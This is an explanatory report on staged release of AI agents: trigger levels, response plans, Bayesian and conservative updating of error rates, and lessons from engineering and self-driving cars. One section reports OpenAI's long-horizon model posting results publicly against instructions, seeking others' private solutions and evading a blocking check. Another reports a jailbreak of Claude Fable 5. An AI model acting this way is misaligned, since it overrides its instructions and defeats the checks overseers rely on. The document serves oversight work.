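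The response should also depend on how reliable the signal is. In the office agent's first stage, the grader is expected to raise 12 flags, 10 of them false. Automatically holding one task per flag until the user approved it would interrupt only 12 tasks in 100,000, whereas suspending the whole agent at each flag would shut it down 12 times in ten days, 10 times because of a false flag. Software can therefore act on an unconfirmed flag if the action is small and easy to reverse.

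Once reviewers have confirmed 11 errors, however, software can carry out the agreed response without waiting for a signature. In the fourth stage, at 250,000 tasks a day and 4 errors per 100,000, waiting over a weekend would lead to about 20 more errors. An automatic stop can leave work half done, such as a meeting the agent has cancelled but not yet rebooked, so the software should give each user a list of unfinished tasks.

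### OpenAI's pause of a long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause during internal use. The company had trained a general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods, and the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored access to it. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it.

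In one incident, OpenAI told the model to report the results of an experiment only on the company's Slack. The model also published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, because the benchmark's instructions asked for that. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries, which a rollback could not have undone. In another incident, the model tried to obtain other participants' private solutions and evaded a check that had blocked it. OpenAI observes that each step in a sequence of actions like this can look acceptable even when the outcome is not.

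Incidents like these led OpenAI to pause access. It had limited the model's use and set up monitoring beforehand, but it mentions no agreed trigger level or response plan in its account. Its evaluations had not captured these failures, so staff probably decided on the pause only after seeing them. OpenAI does not say when the pause began or how long it lasted, only that it had started to restore limited access several weeks before it published the account on 20 July 2026.

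OpenAI first turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that examines the whole course of a task and can pause a session automatically. The user then decides whether to continue. This combines a fast automatic action with human judgment, although the user is the person who most wants the task finished.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop in its part of a computing cluster, but it did no damage because it timed out. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and notes that the model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay. OpenAI has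 seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since access resumed. After several weeks, this is modest evidence, because in the same month OpenAI took a week to learn of its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. A sister model, Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws.

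The order covered only some users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A developer can restrict a group of users only if it already has the information to recognise them.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026) ran a script that contacted the model about once a minute, and lost access at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes later. He received an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that the order did not affect. Anthropic therefore had a substitute ready, at least for users whose work an older model could do.

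Anthropic had not agreed to take this action in such a case. It complied but objected that a narrow way round the safeguards did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

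On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often than before.

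Anthropic says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. It also reports that every older or rival model it tried could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Both claims come from a company that opposed the order. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. Without a published condition for lifting the controls, outsiders cannot tell how much the new classifier contributed to the decision.

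Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. In the draft, severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures against the most severe class as soon as it has confirmed a jailbreak's severity. The draft sets no scores that would trigger particular actions, and no deadline for confirming severity.

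### A response table for the office agent

The table below, invented like the rest of the example, covers the first stage of 100,000 tasks. It uses the trigger levels already calculated for confirmed errors and adds a trigger level of 33 for blocked attempts. If blocked attempts occur at the forecast rate, that level would give a false alarm in about one stage in 200. The company has prepared a draft-only version of the agent, which cannot send, book or delete anything, and has tested the switch to it. If neither the release manager nor the deputy responds by a deadline, software suspends the agent.

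| Trigger level | Response action | Who starts it, and how soon | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 blocked attempts | Hold the stage and examine the attempts | Reviewer on duty, the same day | Reviewers have explained the increase |
| 7 confirmed errors, or an alarm from the sequential test | Hold the stage and look for a common cause | Release manager or deputy, within one working day | The review has found no fault, or the company has tested a repair |
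| 11 confirmed errors | Switch all offices to the draft-only version | Software, within 15 minutes of the eleventh confirmation | The company has tested a repair, and the stage restarts with a count of zero |
| 1 suspected serious incident | Withdraw permission to send mail everywhere, and notify the affected office and any authority the law requires | Any reviewer, within one hour; the release manager or deputy sends the notices the same day | The company has found the cause and tested a repair, or has shown that the suspicion was wrong |
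| Complete logs for fewer than 99% of the day's tasks | Accept no new tasks | Software, within 15 minutes | Logging works again, and reviewers have checked the tasks with missing records |
| A dangerous failure that no other row covers | Suspend the agent | Any reviewer, at once | The release manager or deputy has approved a written explanation and a new trigger level |
| A switch or withdrawal that has not taken effect after 30 minutes | Suspend the agent | Software, at once | The company has repaired the procedure and rehearsed it successfully |

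## Updating the predicted range after each stage

The invented company's prior for the office agent has a shape parameter of 2 and a rate parameter of 1, which gives a mean of 2 out-of-scope actions per 100,000 tasks. Once the first stage provides a real count, the company has to decide how much to change its forecast in response and what range to predict for the next stage.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how to revise a belief when a new result arrives. Each possibility starts with a probability. The rule multiplies that probability by the chance that the result would have occurred if the possibility were true, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Possibilities that made the result more likely gain probability at the expense of the others.

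Christian (2007), in *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise*, gives an example with only two possibilities. An engineer thinks it equally likely that a site does or does not have a layer of soil that could liquefy in an earthquake. A boring finds such a layer 30% of the time if it exists, and wrongly reports one 5% of the time if it does not. If the first boring reports a layer, the probability that it exists rises from 50% to 86%:

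0.3 × 0.5 ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.86

If the boring finds nothing, the probability falls only to 42%, because a boring would probably miss the layer even if it were there. The engineer uses the new probability as the starting point for the second boring. The order of the results doesn't affect the final probability.

### Updating an error rate

The office agent's error rate could have any positive value, so the company has to apply the rule to a whole curve of possibilities. The Gamma distribution makes this easy. For a shape a and a rate parameter b, the height of the curve at a rate λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). If errors occur independently, the chance of k errors in t hundred thousand tasks is proportional to λ^k × e^(−tλ). The product of the two is another Gamma curve, so the update takes two additions:

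new shape = old shape + number of errors

new rate parameter = old rate parameter + exposure, in units of 100,000 tasks

Suppose the agent makes one error in the first stage. The shape becomes 3 and the rate parameter becomes 2. The mean falls from 2 to 1.5 errors per 100,000 tasks, and the central 95% range narrows from 0.24–5.6 to 0.31–3.6. In the second stage, the agent makes four errors in 500,000 tasks. The shape and the rate parameter both become 7, the mean falls to 1.0, and the range narrows to about 0.4–1.9.

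The new mean is a weighted average of the old mean and the observed rate, with weights proportional to the rate parameter and the new exposure. The prior has the same weight as 100,000 observed tasks, so it supplies half the total weight after the first stage and one-seventh after the second.

### The next predicted range

To predict a count, the company combines its uncertainty about the rate with the chance variation in the count, as it did before the first stage. With a shape of 3 and a rate parameter of 2, the probability of exactly k errors in the second stage is:

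P(k) = (k + 1)(k + 2) ÷ 2 × (2/7)³ × (5/7)^k

After the first stage, the company can predict 1 to 20 errors for the second, instead of the 0 to 30 it would have had to predict beforehand.

The company sets its trigger levels the same way as before. A review begins at the highest count in the predicted range, and the release stops at a count that has about a 0.3% chance under the forecast.

| Stage | Tasks | Shape and rate parameter before the stage | Expected errors | Predicted range | Review | Stop |
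|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 2 and 1 | 2 | 0–7 | 7 | 11 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 3 and 2 | 7.5 | 1–20 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 | 5 million | 7 and 7 | 50 | 18–96 | 96 | 122 |

If the true rate is 4 errors per 100,000 tasks, the chance of a review is 11% in the first stage and 53% in the second. In the third stage, a count of 100, which the company originally expected, would now start a review because the agent did better than forecast in the earlier stages, which lowered the predicted range. A count below 18 also needs an explanation. The agent may have improved, or the grader may have started to miss errors.

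Trigger levels that follow the forecast can become too lenient. Suppose the agent had made 19 errors in the second stage, one fewer than the number that triggers a review. The updated mean would be 3.1 errors per 100,000, and the company would expect 157 errors in the third stage. The poor result would raise the trigger levels for the next stage without anyone deciding that more errors were acceptable.

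Geotechnical engineers can prevent this by deriving the threshold from a required level of safety. In Spross and Johansson's method, which Schweckendiek and Korff describe, the threshold is the measurement at which the probability of failure, given that measurement, reaches the highest value the engineers will allow. Spross and Johansson used it to decide when rising water pressure in a slope required emergency stabilisation.

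The invented company can do the same if it first decides what rate is unacceptable. Suppose it accepts at most a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds 4 per 100,000. After 17 errors in the second stage, the chance would be 4.8%, and after 18 it would be 7.3%. The review should therefore start at 18 errors instead of 20. This limit stays in force even if the forecast changes.

Schweckendiek and Korff add that engineers can estimate in advance how likely they are to need a contingency measure, and revise the estimate as work proceeds. Before the first stage, the company would have estimated an 11% chance that the second stage would reach 20 errors. After the first stage, the estimate is 3%, which the company can use to plan its reviewers' time.

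### The precedent in staged construction

Gregory Baecher and Charles Ladd's *Formal observational approach to staged loading* (1997) is the closest engineering precedent for updating a forecast between the stages of a release. When engineers raise an embankment in steps, each new layer of fill increases the water pressure in the soft clay beneath, which could make the embankment slide. The clay then grows stronger as the water drains. In his *2021 Terzaghi Lecture*, Baecher (2023) calls Bayesian updating the logic of Terzaghi's observational approach.

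According to the lecture, the 1997 paper divided uncertainty into scatter in the data and systematic error, as engineers had done for an oil refinery in Kawasaki, Japan. Scatter comes from real variation in the soil and random faults in the tests, and much of it averages out over a large volume of soil. Systematic error comes from biased measurements or too few of them, and it does not average out. Baecher worries more about systematic error because it correlates the errors in different predictions, so many predictions can be wrong together.

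The office agent's counts have the same weakness. The range of 0.4 to 1.9 errors per 100,000 tasks allows for chance, but not for a biased grader. If the grader misses half of all errors, the best estimate of the true rate is 2.0, which lies outside the range. Before the company updates the predicted range, it therefore has to correct its counts for the share of planted errors that the grader missed.

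Engineers have used updating for structures as well as slopes. *Bayesian Updating of Settlement Prediction* (1992) uses measured settlement and water pressure to revise the forecast for a structure on the bed of the North Sea. Schweckendiek and Korff report that updating with measurements taken during construction is rarer than updating with extra site investigations. The mathematics is well established, but engineers have less experience using it to guide work in progress.

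### When the count contradicts the forecast

Suppose the first stage had produced 35 errors instead of one. The response plan switches the agent to draft-only mode at the eleventh confirmed error, so the count could reach 35 only if reviewers confirmed many errors late. Under the prior, the chance of 35 or more errors is 37 ÷ 2^36, or about 5 in 10 billion.

The updating formula still gives an estimate, with a shape of 37 and a rate parameter of 2. The mean is therefore 18.5, halfway between the forecast of 2 and the observed rate of 35, and the 95% range is 13 to 25. The count alone would suggest a rate between 24 and 49. The updated estimate is fairly precise but fits neither the forecast nor the count. If the company repeated the stage with the same agent, the updated forecast would give less than a 1% chance of seeing 35 errors again.

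This happens because the weights in the average depend only on exposure. The prior gets the same weight whether it made the result likely or almost impossible. Bayes' rule compares only the possibilities inside the model, and all of them assume that the simulation resembled real use, that errors occur independently and that the grader works as it did before. A false assumption is a far more likely explanation than a 5-in-10-billion event. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so failures of this size do happen.

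Forecasts based on expert judgment can be overconfident too. Christian recounts a test from 1974, when a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology added fill to an embankment near Boston until it failed. Seven leading experts had predicted how much fill this would take, and their average of 15.6 feet was reasonably close to the actual 18.7. But each had also given a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. Only three of the experts gave minimum and maximum values that enclosed the answer. The audience did better, with 16 of 26 ranges containing it.

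The result would differ if the company had included in its prior the second distribution it considered, with a 5% weight and a mean of 20. If that distribution has a shape of 2 and a rate parameter of 0.1, one error in the first stage would reduce its weight to 0.3%. Eleven errors, the level at which the release stops, would raise it to 56%. After 35 errors the weight would be almost 100%, and the estimated rate would be 33.6, which is close to the count and much better than 18.5. But the company still wouldn't know what went wrong, and it can't predict the next stage without knowing that.

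The plan therefore needs a rule for abandoning the forecast, which the company writes before the stage begins.

1. Staff calculate the lowest count that would have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance under the forecast. For the first stage this is 13.
2. If the confirmed count reaches that level, nobody applies the updating formula. The company withdraws its predicted ranges for all later stages and keeps the agent in draft-only mode.
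3. Staff find out which assumption failed. They check whether the grader changed, whether a single cause produced many of the errors, whether users asked for different things than in the simulation, and whether the simulated tools behaved like the real ones.
4. The company builds a new forecasting model and checks that it can account for the errors. If it uses the 35 errors to build the new prior, it must not add them again in an update, because that would count the same evidence twice.
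5. The release restarts at the first stage with new predicted ranges and trigger levels.

If the company stops a stage early, it has to base the predicted range on the number of tasks actually completed. Under the prior, the chance of eleven errors in 31,000 tasks is about 1 in 800,000, so the company should abandon the forecast even though the count is below 13.

With a 1-in-1,000 limit, the company will occasionally discard a sound forecast. It will then have to run a new simulation and accept some delay, whereas keeping a failed forecast would set the wrong trigger levels for the larger stages.

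### Why old evidence loses value

The updating formula assumes that the error rate is the same in every stage. It uses only the total numbers of errors and tasks, so it cannot detect a trend. Five errors in 600,000 tasks give a mean of 1.0 per 100,000 even if all five occurred in the last 100,000 tasks.

New users can change the rate by bringing different work, as the shared mailboxes did. Attackers change it deliberately. Someone who finds a sentence in an email that makes the agent forward files will use it again and may tell others, so few attacks in the first stage are weak evidence about how many will come in the fourth. The company can also change the rate when it rewrites the agent's instructions or updates its model.

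Civil engineers face a similar problem when forecasting storms and floods. Baecher warns that as the climate changes, past events become a poorer guide to future ones, and forecasts depend more on the choice of model. He expects Bayesian methods to remain useful, but engineers must add the new conditions to the model before updating can account for them.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) state the assumption more strictly than most release plans do. They study software that decides when a self-driving car's safety monitor should intervene, and they count only decisions from one "operational slice", such as dry urban streets by day, at traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one version of the software. A different speed band is a different slice. Even within a slice, they treat independence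 between decisions as an approximation at best.

For the office agent, a slice might be tasks in personal mailboxes with permission to send mail, using one version of the model and its instructions. Narrower slices make old evidence more relevant, but each slice contains less of it. If the company divided the first stage into ten equal slices, it would expect only 0.2 errors in each at the forecast rate.

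Salako and Muhammad mainly examine what happens when the records lack detail. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. In their illustrative log of 50,000 decisions, each kind of failure occurs twice, but a coarse log would record four failures without distinguishing the two kinds. To allow for uncertainty about the prior, they use conservative Bayesian inference, which considers every prior consistent with the assessor's evidence and uses the least favourable result. They find that coarse data can support dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use the data conservatively. They analyse car-safety scenarios mathematically and assume that assessors have labelled each decision correctly.

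The office agent shows how a cautious estimate from coarse data can fail, although for a simpler reason than the one they analyse. Suppose all five errors in the first two stages occurred in tasks that send mail, which made up a tenth of all tasks. The error rate in those tasks is 5 in 60,000, or 8.3 per 100,000. If half the tasks in the third stage send mail, the company should expect about 208 errors. If its log recorded only "out-of-scope action", it would expect 50, and even the top of its predicted range would be 96. The company can avoid this mistake by recording the type of task, the permission involved and the agent's version for every task, including those without errors.

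Labelling can also be difficult when a safeguard works. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a car brakes and no accident follows, the braking was not necessarily needed. The assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The office agent's reviewers have the same difficulty when a user cancels a message the agent was holding, because the message may not have been an error.

### Discounting and hierarchical models

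When conditions change moderately, the company can keep the old data but give them less weight. It multiplies the old error count and exposure by a number between 0 and 1, then adds the results to the original prior. The table shows the effect on the five errors in 600,000 tasks.

| Weight of the old data | Shape | Rate parameter | Mean per 100,000 tasks | Central 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
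| 1 (no discount) | 7 | 7 | 1.0 | 0.40 to 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 1.1 | 0.34 to 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.28 to 3.3 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.24 to 5.6 |

A weight of zero returns the company to its original forecast. After a model update that may not be enough, because the original forecast came from a simulation of the earlier model. The company should then simulate the new version and derive a new prior from the results. Researchers who assess self-driving cars have developed ways to carry evidence across a software change, but Salako and Muhammad note that one of these assumes that the change is an improvement. An update to a language model may reduce one kind of error and increase another, so a developer would need evidence that this assumption holds for each failure mode.

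No formula gives the right weight, so the company should choose it before seeing the new results, preferably from its own record of how much error rates changed after similar updates. Otherwise staff could choose weights that favour good results over bad ones. Discounting widens the range and moves the mean back towards the original forecast, but it cannot produce a forecast of 40 per 100,000 for shared mailboxes if nothing in the prior or the old data points to such a rate.

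A *hierarchical model* gives each stage or group of customers its own error rate and assumes that these rates come from a common distribution. The company can then use the data to estimate the individual rates, their average, and how much they vary.

Suppose the average rate is 1 per 100,000 and the standard deviation between groups is half that, which corresponds to a Gamma distribution with shape and rate parameters both equal to 4. A new group makes 2 errors in 50,000 tasks, an observed rate of 4 per 100,000. Its estimated true rate is (4 + 2) ÷ (4 + 0.5), or about 1.3 per 100,000, because two errors are weak evidence that the group is unusual. If the group made 20 errors in 500,000 tasks, the observed rate would be the same, but the estimate would rise to (4 + 20) ÷ (4 + 5), or about 2.7.

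The same variation makes the third stage harder to predict. If the rate is the same in every stage, the expected 50 errors have a standard deviation of about 20. If rates also vary between stages by half the average, the standard deviation is about 33. More data from the first two stages would help less than the simple formula implies. Even if the company knew the average rate exactly, the standard deviation would be 26, not the 7 given by the simple formula. To learn how much rates vary, the company needs results from many different groups. Two stages are far too few, so at first it has to use an estimate from other releases or make a cautious assumption.

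A hierarchical model is based on the assumption that a new group's rate comes from the same distribution as the earlier groups' rates. This is plausible for another hundred ordinary offices, but not for attackers who study the agent to make it fail. The company should forecast the attackers' effect separately, using tests in which skilled people attack the agent.

### CENTRY and continual updating

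The company in the example updates its forecast between stages and tracks one error rate. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system that would update continually and also look for the source of the risk. The system would predict how an AI system will interact with its environment, measure the difference between the prediction and what happens, infer a possible cause, and revise its model. Based on the new estimates, it would then change which data, hardware or models the AI system may use.

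CENTRY represents risk with hidden variables, which it infers from behaviour because it cannot observe them. One set changes quickly and follows the current interaction. Three other sets change slowly and represent risks from the system's datasets, hardware and models. This separation is meant to distinguish an unusual day from a lasting deterioration, which the office agent's simple total cannot do.

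Banerjee and Raju prove, under stated assumptions, results about how quickly CENTRY detects a change, how often it raises false alarms, and whether risk stays within a set budget. A developer would have to establish separately that those assumptions hold for a deployed system. The paper also works through an illustrative example, but it does not demonstrate that CENTRY would reduce harm in a real release.

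The cause is particularly hard to find. Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm, the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability, but CENTRY observes neither the harm function nor the probabilities. Banerjee and Raju divide the total risk among datasets, hardware and models for practical purposes, but acknowledge that behaviour alone may not show which component is responsible, so two different explanations could fit the same 35 errors equally well.

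The paper calls the three-part division a "restricted first approximation" and says that developers could add components for deployment context, human oversight, external tools and interactions among AI systems. A staged release would need at least the component for deployment context. When the office agent reaches shared mailboxes, its error rate rises although its data, hardware and model are unchanged. Without a component for the new setting, CENTRY could wrongly attribute the increase to one of those three and restrict it.

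## Deciding whether to widen the release

The company also has to consider serious incidents, such as a payroll file sent to a stranger. A single one triggers the response agreed in advance. Suppose the first stage ends with no such incident in 100,000 tasks. The company then has to decide whether that record justifies opening the second stage, which is five times as large.

### What a clean stage shows

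If incidents occur independently at a rate of p per task, the chance of seeing none in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This result is called the rule of three. If no incidents occur in n tasks, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is near 3/n.

For the office agent, the bound is 3 serious incidents per 100,000 tasks. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains what the 95% means. If the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because calculating that probability requires a prior. At a rate equal to the bound, the second stage would contain 15 serious incidents on average. The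 company also has to correct this bound, like its error counts, for incidents that its monitoring misses.

To decide on the next stage, the company needs to know the chance that the stage will be free of serious incidents. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call this the real question and treat the failure rate as a mathematical step towards answering it. The simplest prior is uniform, which makes every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n clean tasks, Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the next m tasks will also be clean:

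∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

With n = 100,000 clean tasks so far, this formula gives only a one in six chance that the next m = 500,000 will also be clean. The company would need about 9.5 million clean tasks to raise that chance to 95%.

However, a uniform prior is a strange belief to hold about a product, because it implies that, before release, the agent had an even chance of causing a serious incident in more than half of its tasks. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for an assessor who claims to know little, puts more weight on very low and very high rates. With the same record, the Jeffreys prior gives a 41% chance of a clean second stage. Zhao and colleagues warn that a complete prior usually contains assumptions that the assessor cannot justify, and that these assumptions matter most when there are few or no failures.

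### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Muhammad applied to driving records, does not require a complete prior. The developer states only the beliefs it can defend, and the method uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

Suppose the invented company is 90% sure that the agent cannot send payroll files to strangers, because a simple program outside the model blocks such messages. The company makes no claim about how often the agent would send them if that program had a flaw. Before the first stage, it can guarantee only a 90% chance that a stage of any size will pass without an incident, because a flaw might cause one almost at once.

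After 100,000 clean tasks, a flaw that causes frequent incidents is unlikely. Let x be the chance that a flaw, if there is one, would have caused no incident in the first stage. The two stages together contain six times as many tasks as the first, so the chance that a flaw stays hidden through both is x⁶. The chance of a clean second stage is therefore:

(0.9 + 0.1x⁶) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1x)

This expression is lowest, at about 94%, when x is 0.69, which corresponds to a flaw that causes an incident about once in 270,000 tasks. Such a flaw has a 69% chance of causing no incidents in the first stage and an 84% chance of causing at least one in the second. A more frequent flaw would probably have caused an incident already, and a rarer one would be more likely to stay hidden in the second stage.

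The table applies the three methods to each widening in the invented plan, assuming that every earlier stage was clean.

| Stage to open | Clean tasks so far | Tasks in the stage | Upper bound per 100,000 tasks (rule of three) | Expected incidents at that bound | Chance of a clean stage, uniform prior | Guaranteed chance, 90% prior belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 3 | 15 | 17% | 94% |
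| 3 | 600,000 | 5 million | 0.5 | 25 | 11% | 93% |
| 4 | 5.6 million | 50 million | 0.05 | 27 | 10% | 93% |

The guarantee depends on the size of the next stage relative to the clean record, and it does not improve from stage to stage because the later stages grow faster than the record does. For a 95% guarantee each time, the company could make each stage only about three times as large as everything before it, and would need six stages instead of four to reach the same total.

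The company must start each calculation from its original 90% belief and the whole clean record, to avoid counting the same tasks twice. It must also repeat the search for the least favourable prior each time. For the third stage, the most dangerous flaw is one that causes an incident about once in 2.2 million tasks.

### How much depends on the prior belief

Bishop and colleagues calculated how strongly a developer must believe beforehand that a failure is impossible in order to reach a given guarantee.

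| Size of the next stage, relative to the clean record | Belief needed for a 90% guarantee | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 94% |
| 3 times | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

When a release widens in small steps, much of the confidence in the next stage comes from operation so far without failures. If the next stage is 100 times as large as that operating record, nearly all of the confidence has to come from the prior belief. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air".

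The company therefore needs a good reason for its 90%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest starting with similar systems that passed similar checks and finding what share of them turned out to be free of safety faults. History gives reasons for caution. Bishop and colleagues point out that the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it, although its developers had spent heavily on verification. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), they add the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where advance assessments were badly wrong. If the office agent's company should have been only 50% sure, its guarantee for the second stage would be 65%.

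It is also hard to believe that a complex machine-learning system can never fail. Bishop and colleagues consider this plausible for some simple safety monitors, which is why the invented company bases its belief on the separate blocking program. For more complex systems, a developer might claim only that the failure rate is below some very low limit. Suppose the company is confident that the system fails in fewer than one in 100 million tasks. The remaining risk would add at most half a percentage point to the danger in the second stage, but in the fourth stage, with 50 million tasks, it could mean a 39% chance of at least one incident. Completing more tasks without an incident would not improve the guarantee unless the company also justified a lower limit.

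A developer usually has several serious failure modes to consider. If it can guarantee a 94% chance of avoiding each of five failure modes, it can guarantee only a 70% chance of avoiding all five.

### The numbers for self-driving cars

Researchers developed much of this reasoning for software in which failures are rare and severe, and have recently applied it to self-driving cars. In the United States, there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe, which is the figure in a widely cited RAND Corporation study. Strigini (2021) calculates that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour.

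Zhao and colleagues (2019) calculated how prior belief changes this number. Suppose the manufacturer aims for a car 100 times as safe as human drivers and wants a 95% probability that the car at least matches them.

| Evidence the assessor uses | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Road testing only (the RAND figure) | 275 million |
| Road testing and a 90% prior belief that the car meets the goal | 69 million |
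| Road testing and a 10% prior belief that the car meets the goal | 476 million |

In this case, the least favourable prior allows only two possibilities, that the car just meets the goal or that it is barely worse than human drivers. A 90% belief that the car meets the goal means odds of 9 to 1. To raise that belief to 95%, or 19 to 1, the clean miles have to roughly double the odds. Starting from a 10% belief, they have to multiply the odds by 171 to reach the same level. So a weak prior belief can make the requirement stricter than the rule of three.

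Even the lowest figure exceeded the industry's record at the time. According to the 2020 paper, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles, during which its cars' software had changed. The paper extends the method to new versions and new environments, where the developer must state how the old failure rate relates to the new one. It also warns against inferring safety from a fall in disengagements, when a human driver takes over. A car can improve on that measure without becoming safer, and the earlier paper notes that companies may then try to improve the measure instead of safety.

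### Widening step by step

Bishop and colleagues use the guarantee to plan how quickly a fleet of cars can grow. In a process they call confidence bootstrapping, some initial confidence justifies a little driving, and completing it without an accident justifies more. The fleet's "confidence horizon" at any moment is how much more it can drive while the chance of no accident stays above a chosen level.

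In one of their examples, a developer is 80% confident that its car causes no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and it wants each period of testing to have at least a 90% chance of being accident-free. According to their table, it can plan for three times as much driving as it has already done. The developer runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. By the end of the third month it has 13 vehicle-months of accident-free driving and can continue for another 39, which is about 4.3 months with nine cars. The approximation holds for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months, when the small remaining accident rate adds little risk.

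A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner because more cars are driving. If the horizon is five times the past driving, a fleet of constant size can continue for five more years after a safe year. A fleet that new cars join at a steady rate can continue for only about another year and a half. An AI developer has the same problem when it gains users. With a horizon of 300,000 tasks, the office agent could run for 30 days at 10,000 tasks a day but only 6 days at 50,000.

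The method assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues think it could cover the whole lifetime of a truck in a mine or a train on a closed line. For cars sold to the public, they recommend it only for early operation, because frequent updates and new roads soon undermine the assumption. A single accident also disproves the belief that the failure is impossible, and the developer must then use the methods for updating from observed incidents.

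### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a professor who works on self-driving car safety, argues that this kind of reasoning exposes the public to undue risk. In his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he rejects plans that use early miles without incident to justify more testing, including those based on a belief that the car is "probably perfect". He sees the same problem in phased deployment of software updates.

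In *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, Koopman (2023) argued in part that companies had driven far too few miles to prove their vehicles safe. He put the distance needed at more than 100 million miles, when each company in San Francisco had driven about 5 million. He compared declaring victory at that point to getting a medal after the first mile or so of a marathon.

The newsletter article *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a "heavy tail": a huge number of unusual situations that are each unlikely but together too common to ignore. Suppose the office agent had 10,000 different flaws, each causing a serious incident once in a billion tasks. Together they would cause one incident per 100,000 tasks. In a stage of 5 million tasks, the company would see about 50 incidents, nearly all with different causes. Fixing every flaw behind them would lower the incident rate by only about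 0.5%. Koopman (2021) wrote that brute force can achieve the first few "nines" of reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) but not all of them.

He would instead base confidence on a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer relies on rigorous engineering, feasible validation and a strong safety culture, and uses experience on the road to correct the argument. For the office agent, the company would have to explain why the blocking program recognises payroll files in every format that customers use. If a file in an unfamiliar format got past the program, that would show a gap in the explanation, even if no file had reached a stranger.

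Bishop and colleagues' paper contains an answer to Koopman, although it was published before his talk. They call incremental deployment the only sure way to build up evidence of sufficient safety. A test track or simulation cannot reproduce everything on public roads, so somebody has to be exposed first, and a developer can calculate and limit the risk of each step. They also say their approach fits the continually updated safety case that Koopman advocates. Regulators have limited exposure more crudely. RAND describes an American exemption process that capped sales of vehicles not meeting federal safety standards at 2,500 a year per exemption, while the industry sought as many as 100,000.

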